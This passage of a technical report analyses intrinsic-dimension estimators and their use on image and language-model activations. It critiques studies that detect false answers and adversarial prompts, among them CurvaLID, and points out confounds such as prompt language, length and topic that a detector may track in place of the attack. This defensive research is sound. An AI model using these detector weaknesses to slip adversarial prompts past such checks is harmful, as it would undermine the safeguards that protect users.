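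**Projecting the input.** Moving the input to the nearest point on the plane through its neighbours removes the offset but keeps any extra directions within the data. If all the neighbours lie in the plane and the input is a distance h from it (the residual), each distance r_i becomes √(r_i² − h²). The made-up distances from the start of this report, 1.80, 1.85, 1.90, 1.95 and 2.00, gave an estimate of 19.2. With h = 1.75, they become 0.42, 0.60, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.97, and the estimate falls to 2.9 (calculated here).

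Projection is fairly safe at small k, even if the data have more dimensions than the plane can hold. In an evenly filled 40-dimensional ball with k = 20, the residual is at most about 22% of the neighbour distance, so removing it lowers the estimate by only about 5%. Projection has a larger effect when independent noise dominates all the distances. It then removes about half of every squared distance, even for normal inputs, and roughly halves their estimates. Both results were calculated for this report.

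Where data are sparse, curvature can also give an input on the manifold a large residual, as if the input were off the manifold. If the manifold has a radius of curvature R and the neighbours are a distance s away in all directions, the plane through them misses the input by about s²/(2R). At s = R/2, this is a quarter of s (worked here).

None of these measurements is likely to detect a standard attack in the pixel space of CIFAR-10, where the attack hardly changes the distances between images. They would be more useful at the dense layers, where the 2018 detector's signal appeared.

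At the softmax output, however, a high estimate may have a cause other than the three in the table. In the earlier example of an image split between two classes, the neighbours form two tight clusters in opposite directions, so every squared cosine is close to 1 and ABID is about 1. PCA finds a single large component and no residual, and projection changes nothing (worked here). The mean cosine, without squaring, does separate this case from a distant input, because it is about 0 between two equal clusters, where the opposite directions cancel, and close to 1 far from all the data.

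### Estimators built on generative models

One can also estimate dimension from a generative model, without looking for neighbours. LIDL, the method of Tempczyk and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the data. Noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate spreads a d-dimensional surface in D-dimensional space into the D − d perpendicular directions, so the density at the surface falls in proportion to σ^−(D−d). LIDL trains density models at several noise levels, fits a line to log density against log σ, and adds D to the slope to estimate d.

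Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, introduced a faster version called FLIPD. It uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. Such a network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. If s_σ(x) is the score at x for noise level σ, then

FLIPD = D + σ² (div s_σ(x) + |s_σ(x)|²),

where the divergence, div, is the sum of each component's rate of change along its own axis. This equals D plus the slope of log density against log σ, so a single trained model is enough.

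Now place the input at a height h above a flat, evenly filled m-dimensional patch. The noise must cover the distance h, so the log density at the input is

−(D − m) ln σ − h²/(2σ²) + constant.

Its derivative with respect to ln σ is −(D − m) + h²/σ². Adding D gives (worked here)

m + h²/σ².

The score formula gives the same result. The score points back to the patch with length h/σ², and its divergence is −(D − m)/σ².

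These estimators therefore respond to an offset just as nearest-neighbour growth rates do. The growth rate at in-patch radius s is m + m h²/s². The two expressions are equal when s = σ√m, which is the typical length of a Gaussian step in m dimensions. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, make the connection exact for finite data. They show that a score fitted perfectly to the training points gives

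FLIPD = Σ w_i |X_i − x|² / σ²,

where the weights w_i add up to 1 and fall off with distance from x as a Gaussian of width σ. This is an average squared distance to nearby training points, measured in units of σ². They also split it into the spread of those points around their weighted mean, and the squared distance from x to that mean. Above a flat patch, these two parts are m and h²/σ².

A density slope matters too, but with the opposite dependence on σ. Tempczyk and colleagues found that, for data with a standard normal distribution along a line, the error of LIDL grows with the square of the distance t from the mean. The exact value at a single noise level is

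1 − σ²/(1 + σ²) + σ²t²/(1 + σ²)².

At t = 6, this is 3.6 for σ = 0.3 and 1.3 for σ = 0.1 (calculated here). As the noise decreases, the effect of the slope disappears and the effect of an offset grows. Plotting the estimate against σ therefore serves the same purpose as varying the radius.

Kamkari and colleagues draw such plots and look for a knee, where the curve levels off. This gave average dimensions of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST. Thordsen and Schubert obtained only 10 or 11 for MNIST from distances, so a value of 100 means different things for different estimators. With U-Nets, a stronger kind of network for images, the knees did not give sensible estimates, and Kamkari and colleagues chose the noise level by hand.

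Even then, FLIPD ranked images sensibly. On CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with compressed PNG size was 0.82, compared with 0.33 for ESS and 0.30 for local PCA. More detailed images take more space to store, so a high value at an ordinary image probably reflects more ways for the image to vary. The same inference doesn't hold for an altered image, because an offset from the data manifold can also raise the value.

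### Do the theorems or tests cover inputs off the manifold?

The accuracy theorems don't help to tell extra directions from distance, because they cover only points on the manifold. Tempczyk and colleagues prove their result for such points, although their algorithm accepts any point. Kamkari and colleagues define dimension only where data can occur, and prove that FLIPD converges on flat surfaces. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) extends the proof to curved manifolds. Seo and colleagues show that the error at points on the manifold shrinks in proportion to σ². At any fixed distance off the manifold, however, the formula above goes to infinity as σ goes to zero.

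There appear to be no direct tests on inputs moved off a manifold by a known distance. In the closest experiment, Tempczyk and colleagues measured LIDL at the middle of each of two long parallel line segments, where the test point is on one line but offset from the other. The estimate rose above 1 when the noise was about as large as the gap, and returned to about 1 when the noise was much larger. By this report's offset calculation, the estimate should peak at 1.56 when σ is 0.63 times the gap. The rise is small because each test point also has data on its own line.

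For an adversarial image, distance from the manifold could raise FLIPD much more than a nearest-neighbour estimate, because a diffusion model allows noise levels far below the distance between training images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of about 3. If the whole perturbation points away from the manifold, it adds about 3 to FLIPD at σ = 1 and about 300 at σ = 0.1 (calculated here). Random noise of the same length would add nearly as much. FLIPD may therefore detect small departures from the manifold well, but the extra 300 would not be a count of directions.

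This prediction depends on the network having learned the manifold between its training images. If it had only fitted the training points perfectly, Seo and colleagues' formula would give an ordinary CIFAR-10 test image, which is about 9.5 from its nearest neighbour, a value of at least 9,000 at σ = 0.1. That is almost three times the number of pixel values. A training image would get a value near zero, because the nearest point is the image itself (both values calculated here).

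The number of training points also limits what a model can learn. Seo and colleagues show that, for n training points on a d-dimensional manifold, the best possible squared error is of order 1/(nσ^d) over the range of σ they study. The bound applies to any estimator that uses only those points, including one that first trains a score network. For 50,000 points on a 10-dimensional manifold about one unit across, nσ^d is only about 49 at σ = 0.5 (calculated here).

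Imperfect learning also causes errors. Kamkari and colleagues sometimes got negative values from FLIPD, although an average of squared distances can't be negative. Leung and colleagues conclude from their theorem that such values must come from a badly learned score.

### Counting the directions of the score

Other estimators count directions instead of adding up sizes. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) relies on the score pointing straight towards the manifold at points close to it. The method adds a little noise to a data point many times and collects the score at each noisy copy. These vectors should span all the directions perpendicular to the manifold, so subtracting the number of independent directions from D gives the manifold's dimension. On spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, the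 method estimated 11 and 51.

An offset can change the method's answer even though the scores still span the same number of directions. Singular values measure how strongly a set of vectors extends in each direction, and the method looks for the largest drop between consecutive ones. Above a flat patch, every score contains the same offset h plus fresh noise of size σ in each perpendicular direction. The singular values are then proportional to √(h² + σ²) in the offset direction, to σ in the other perpendicular directions, and to almost nothing within the patch. Once h exceeds √3σ, or about 1.7σ, the largest drop comes right after the singular value for the offset direction. The method then counts only one perpendicular direction and returns D − 1 (worked here).

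The method may also return D − 1 for normal inputs. In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) tested it on 900-dimensional data in 3,072 coordinates and found an average error of 2,171, exactly the error it would have if it returned D − 1, or 3,071, every time. Kamkari and colleagues also found that the method's estimates at the recommended settings were nearly always close to the ambient dimension.

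Osada's own method, LHSD, measures how quickly the score changes in each direction, using the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the negative log density. The Hessian's eigenvalues are about 1/σ² in directions perpendicular to the manifold and close to zero along it. LHSD counts the small eigenvalues, using a smooth cutoff at c/σ². The offset term h²/(2σ²) has the same second derivative at every height h, so above a flat patch the count stays at m (worked here). In theory, LHSD can therefore give the number of directions in the data even when the input lies off the manifold.

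A density slope should not change the count much either. For a Gaussian cloud, the second derivatives of the log density are the same in the centre as in the sparse outskirts. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 1, the eigenvalues along it are 1/(1 + σ²), well below a cutoff of 0.1/σ² when σ = 0.1 (calculated for this report). Of the estimators considered here, LHSD comes closest to isolating extra directions.

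Curvature limits this advantage. For an input a distance h inside a sphere of radius R, the eigenvalues along the surface are about −h/((R − h)σ²). LHSD uses only their magnitude, so with c = 0.1, one of the settings Osada used, they reach the cutoff when h is about 9% of R. Beyond that, LHSD starts to discard real directions, and its estimate falls below m (calculated here). The same input could then have a normal or low LHSD count and a high LID estimate.

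On nine synthetic datasets with 100 to 3,072 coordinates, LHSD had an average error of 6.6 dimensions, compared with 307 for FLIPD and 932 for LIDL. The noise level must still be chosen carefully, because the cutoff has to fall in the gap between the small and large eigenvalues. Osada provides a check for this based on the number of eigenvalues near the cutoff.

In principle, subtracting the LHSD count from FLIPD at the same noise level σ would leave h²/σ², which gives the offset h (derived here). On curved data, the errors are still too large for this to work. Osada measured an average FLIPD error of 783 on a curved 900-dimensional manifold in 3,072 coordinates, more than twice the 300 that an 8/255 perturbation would add at σ = 0.1.

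## What do pointwise estimates on language-model activations measure?

Researchers have reported high LID estimates at adversarial prompts and false answers, but have not shown that these estimates reflect extra directions. The gap between adversarial and normal prompts is large, but it comes from a small separate network, and the adversarial prompts' distance from normal ones could explain it. The gap between false and true answers almost disappeared in two later tests.

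### True and false answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a vector of activations for every token. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) tested whether the LID of these vectors can be used to detect false answers. Two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The researchers represented each answer by the vector at its last token and found its 500 nearest neighbours among the answers to other questions in the same dataset. They used the layer just after the one where the LID estimates were highest overall.

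True answers had lower LID estimates than false ones. As a detector of false answers, LID had an average AUC of 74.6% for the smaller model and 76.4% for the larger. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times, reached 69.4% and 73.6%. The LID figures include a correction for uneven density, which extrapolates the estimate to a neighbour distance of zero. Without this correction, the maximum-likelihood estimate did almost as well, with 73.7% and 75.1%.

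Yin and colleagues suggest that a false answer has more dimensions because it mixes the human distribution behind the prompt with the model's own. But the model also writes its true answers, so those would mix the two distributions as well. Yin and colleagues also found that human answers had lower dimension than false model answers at every position in the text, but these answers differ in who wrote them as well as in whether they are true.

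Each neighbourhood also covers a quarter of the dataset (500 of 2,000 answers), so the estimate depends heavily on where an answer lies in the dataset. In the ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud described earlier, the growth rate at the radius that holds a quarter of the data is about 5.0 at the centre, 5.7 at a typical point and 8.2 at a point 6 units from the centre (calculated here). False answers could therefore score higher just because they are less typical.

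Answer length could also matter. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. In the usual version of this score, an answer of n words that contains a two-word reference answer scores 4/(n + 2), so a correct seven-word answer would count as false (our calculation). If long answers also tend to have higher LID, the detector would partly be measuring length. But the AUC for the smaller model on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 77.1% to 79.1%, when the prompt included five example questions with answers, which should make answers more uniform in length. This suggests that length isn't the full explanation.

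The paper's main comparison includes entropy scores, the model's own judgement of its answer and a trained classifier, but no neighbour-distance or density score on the same activations. It therefore doesn't test whether the estimates measure dimension rather than distance or density.

### Two later tests found almost no signal

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, reran the LID method as a baseline, using the same rule for choosing the layer. Three of their datasets also appear in the original study:

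| Dataset | Llama-2-7B, Yin and colleagues, AUC (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues, AUC (%) | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues, AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 76.7 | 50.6 | 52.7 |
| TriviaQA | 77.1 | 49.9 | 49.7 |
| HotpotQA | 70.8 | 51.7 | 55.2 |

LID averaged 53.0% for the Llama model and 55.8% for Mistral across the five question-answering datasets. The activations did contain information about correctness, since small classifiers trained on them averaged 72.5% and 85.3% at well-chosen layers.

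Several differences could explain the drop. Wang and colleagues used newer models, and they asked a language model to judge any answer that wasn't an exact match, so a correct but wordy answer would usually count as correct. They also found that the rule for choosing the layer often missed the best one by a wide margin.

Measuring at the last token works poorly for some answers. Wang and colleagues found that the Llama model often kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit, repeating itself, contradicting its first answer or going off topic. The last token's activations then reflect this extra text more than the answer. Cutting each response after its first sentence improved every detection method they tried, including LID. Detection improved markedly, but the overall dimension of the activations at the selected layers hardly changed, so correctness can become easier to detect without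 a change in dimension.

Their own method also uses intrinsic dimension, but only to choose a layer. It calculates one value per layer for the whole dataset and picks the first lasting peak, because a later, often higher peak near the output tends to be less useful. This can find an informative layer, but it does not show what a high value at a single answer means. The main comparison again has no neighbour-distance or density baseline, so it does not test the competing interpretations.

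*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the other test. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and gave the models a correct and an incorrect answer to each question instead of letting them write their own. With k = 20, LID had an AUC between 51.1% and 57.8% on nine models. LID scored this low even though Cho and colleagues tried both high and low values as the sign of a correct answer and kept whichever gave the better result.

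However, their design may make LID look weaker than it is. The correct and incorrect answers to a question share all the text before the answer, so their activations may lie close together and have many of the same neighbours. Their LID estimates would then be similar whether the answers were correct or not. The design also used far fewer neighbours than the original 500, so this is not an exact replication.

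### Distances to two class means

Cho and colleagues found that a much simpler score works well on the same activations. They averaged the vectors for correct answers and those for incorrect answers, then classified each new answer by which average was closer. After they used the labels to reduce the activations to eight dimensions, this method gave AUCs of 77.7% to 94.4% on the nine models. Without that reduction, but with every coordinate rescaled to the same spread, it gave 71.9% to 91.0%. More elaborate classifiers did little or no better, and using several averages per class made the results worse. They conclude that each class forms a single cluster, and that the two clusters have similar shapes but different positions.

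If so, a LID estimate should be nearly useless for telling correct and incorrect answers apart. Suppose the two classes form equally large clouds with the same symmetrical shape. Reflecting every point through the midpoint between the two averages swaps the clouds without changing any distance. Any score based only on distances to unlabelled neighbours, including LID, r_k and kernel density, must then have the same distribution in both classes and an AUC of exactly 50% (worked here). The classes differ only in position, which these scores don't measure.

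The symmetry breaks if one class is larger. If most answers are true, false answers lie farther from the centre of the combined data, where growth rates are higher in the Gaussian example. This might explain why LID worked on the models' own answers in 2024 but not on TruthfulQA's equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If so, the effect should reverse on datasets where most answers are false. If most HotpotQA answers were false, the AUC of 70.8% there, in the usual direction, is evidence against this explanation.

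Cho and colleagues also compared several scores that need no labels, including the density-based local outlier factor (LOF).

| Score | GPT-2 AUC (%) | Mistral-7B AUC (%) | Llama-3.2-1B AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | 54.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| LOF | 52.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 |
| Distance to nearest cluster centre | 52.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| Length of the activation vector | 50.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 |
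| Best score trained with labels | 75.7 | 89.0 | 88.1 |

This is the closest any of these language-model studies comes to the missing baseline. Local dimension beat LOF by 0.6 to 3.4 points, but its own results had a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 points, so the lead is not convincing. On two of the three models, vector length did better than either. The comparison doesn't include r_k itself.

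The class-mean result has limits too. It needs labelled answers, and classifiers trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged only 39% to 66% on three other datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the AUC fell from 95.7% for supplied answers to 68.8% for answers the model chose itself. A score that needs no labels would therefore be useful if it worked. Cho and colleagues do not report training a classifier on the two class-mean distances with and without the LID estimate, which would test whether dimension adds any information.

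### Adversarial prompts

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, report a far larger effect for prompts designed to make a language model produce harmful or wrong output. Each point in their LID calculation is a whole prompt, and its coordinates come from separate models rather than the language model under attack. RoBERTa first turns each word into a vector. A small convolutional network is then trained to identify which of four benign datasets a prompt comes from, and the 128 activations in its last hidden layer are the prompt's coordinates. The pseudocode takes a set of reference points as input, but the paper doesn't specify whether they include adversarial prompts.

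Yung and colleagues use a method-of-moments estimate. If μ is the mean distance to the nearest neighbours and w is the distance to the k-th, the estimate is

μ / (w − μ).

The formula in the main text multiplies this by k, while the pseudocode does not. The factor does not affect detection, but it changes how many directions the value would represent. CurvaLID combines this estimate with two measures of curvature, which depend on the angles between consecutive word vectors and on the vectors' lengths.

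On 1,200 benign and 1,319 adversarial prompts, CurvaLID classified 99.2% correctly, including every adversarial prompt. The LID score alone classified 95.8% correctly. The paper gives 77.7% for the two curvature measures alone, but the same table gives them 96.0% on benign prompts and 88.4% on adversarial ones. These figures can't all be right, because overall accuracy can't be lower than accuracy on both groups. Much of CurvaLID's accuracy clearly comes from the LID score, which averaged 3.5 for benign prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones.

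By the formula without the factor k, an average neighbour is about 78% as far away as the k-th neighbour for a benign prompt, and 95% as far for an adversarial one (calculated here). The training could produce this difference without extra dimensions. A network that learns to separate four datasets tends to pack the prompts from each one into a tight cluster. A prompt from none of these datasets may land outside every cluster, about equally far from all its neighbours. An offset of about 1.7 times the radius of the neighbourhood would raise an estimate from 3.5 to 19.5 and roughly double the distance to the k-th neighbour (calculated here).

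Yung and colleagues describe adversarial prompts as lying in "complex and sparse regions", which combines two of the competing readings. They report no neighbour-distance or density baseline for whole prompts, so neither reading has been tested. They replaced the final classifier with LOF and got about 91% accuracy, but they applied LOF to the LID and curvature scores, not to the prompts' activations.

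### Length, language and topic

A prompt can be unusual for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as its length. CurvaLID pads all prompts to the same length, and its hidden layer has separate weights for each position in the text. If an adversarial prompt is much longer than the benign ones, it fills positions that contained only padding in most of the training data. This could move it away from the benign clusters regardless of its content.

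To check for an effect of length, Yung and colleagues removed benign prompts shorter than the median of 106 characters, and accuracy stayed at 99.0%. Very short benign prompts therefore don't explain the accuracy, but this check didn't match the two groups for length. Length does affect other dimension estimates on text. When they calculated one overall dimension for the words in each prompt, it correlated strongly with prompt length (0.92) and did not separate benign from adversarial prompts.

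A more serious problem is that the multilingual test confounds harmfulness with language. CurvaLID caught at least 98.4% of harmful prompts in each of nine languages other than English, but the benign prompts came from the same English datasets as before. A detector that flagged everything not written in English would have done just as well. Testing benign prompts in the same nine languages would show whether CurvaLID responds to the attack or the language.

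The English test has a similar weakness. One of the adversarial sets, MathAttack, consists of altered maths word problems, but none of the benign sets consists of unaltered ones. CurvaLID's perfect score on MathAttack may therefore partly reflect the topic. When Yung and colleagues trained on two benign datasets and tested on the other two, the false alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 5.9%, so changing the dataset alone has some effect. A fair test would match each adversarial prompt with a benign one of similar length, language and topic before applying the comparison at equal r_k.

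Yin and colleagues report that their truthfulness score still worked when the neighbours came from a different dataset. But a high estimate is harder to interpret in that case, because every input, true or false, may be some distance from the reference set.

### Common words and very large coordinates

Another problem with estimates for individual words is that common words dominate the neighbourhoods. Yung and colleagues calculated the LID of each word using the other words in the same prompt as the reference set. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "to". The average LID was around 10 for most benign and adversarial datasets, but one dataset had a standard deviation over 200. Removing common words and punctuation cut that dataset's average from 24.5 to 7.2 and brought every dataset's standard deviation to 2.3 or less. The estimates for benign and adversarial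 prompts still overlapped too much to separate the two.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, controlled for some of these effects. They replaced up to 30% of the tokens in ordinary text, using either an attack that chose the most disruptive replacements or random tokens at the same positions. The attack raised the estimated dimension of GPT-2's activations more than the random replacements did, so the number and position of the changes can't explain the difference. The experiment did not match the frequency of the replacement tokens, however, so frequency could still explain it.

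Chan and colleagues used the two-nearest-neighbours (2NN) estimate described earlier, pooled over a batch of tokens. As in the speech experiment, altered inputs can be neighbours of one another, so real variation among them could raise the estimate. Some kinds of damage to a text raised the estimate, but heavy typing errors and random character changes lowered it in GPT-2's early layers. Chan and colleagues did not run a neighbour-distance or density baseline, so the cause of the increase remains untested. A pooled estimate also can't show which individual tokens have high values. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2026) use changes in local dimension to follow a model's training and report that a rise detects overfitting, which is evidence about the model's progress rather than about a particular input.

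A few very large activation coordinates can distort all these distances. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate accounts for about 71% of the average squared distance between two vectors. An input with an extreme value in that coordinate is far from all its neighbours in the same direction, which raises its LID estimate just as an offset from the data manifold would.

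Cho and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind in GPT-2. Distances to the two class means gave an AUC of 47% on its raw activations, but 72% after they rescaled every coordinate to the same spread. In the four other models they compared, rescaling added less than two points. Chan and colleagues removed the five most variable coordinates before measuring how similar the original and altered activations were, but they describe no such step for the dimension estimate. A simple check would be to recalculate LID with rescaled coordinates. If a high value disappeared, it would have been due to a few coordinates rather than many new directions.
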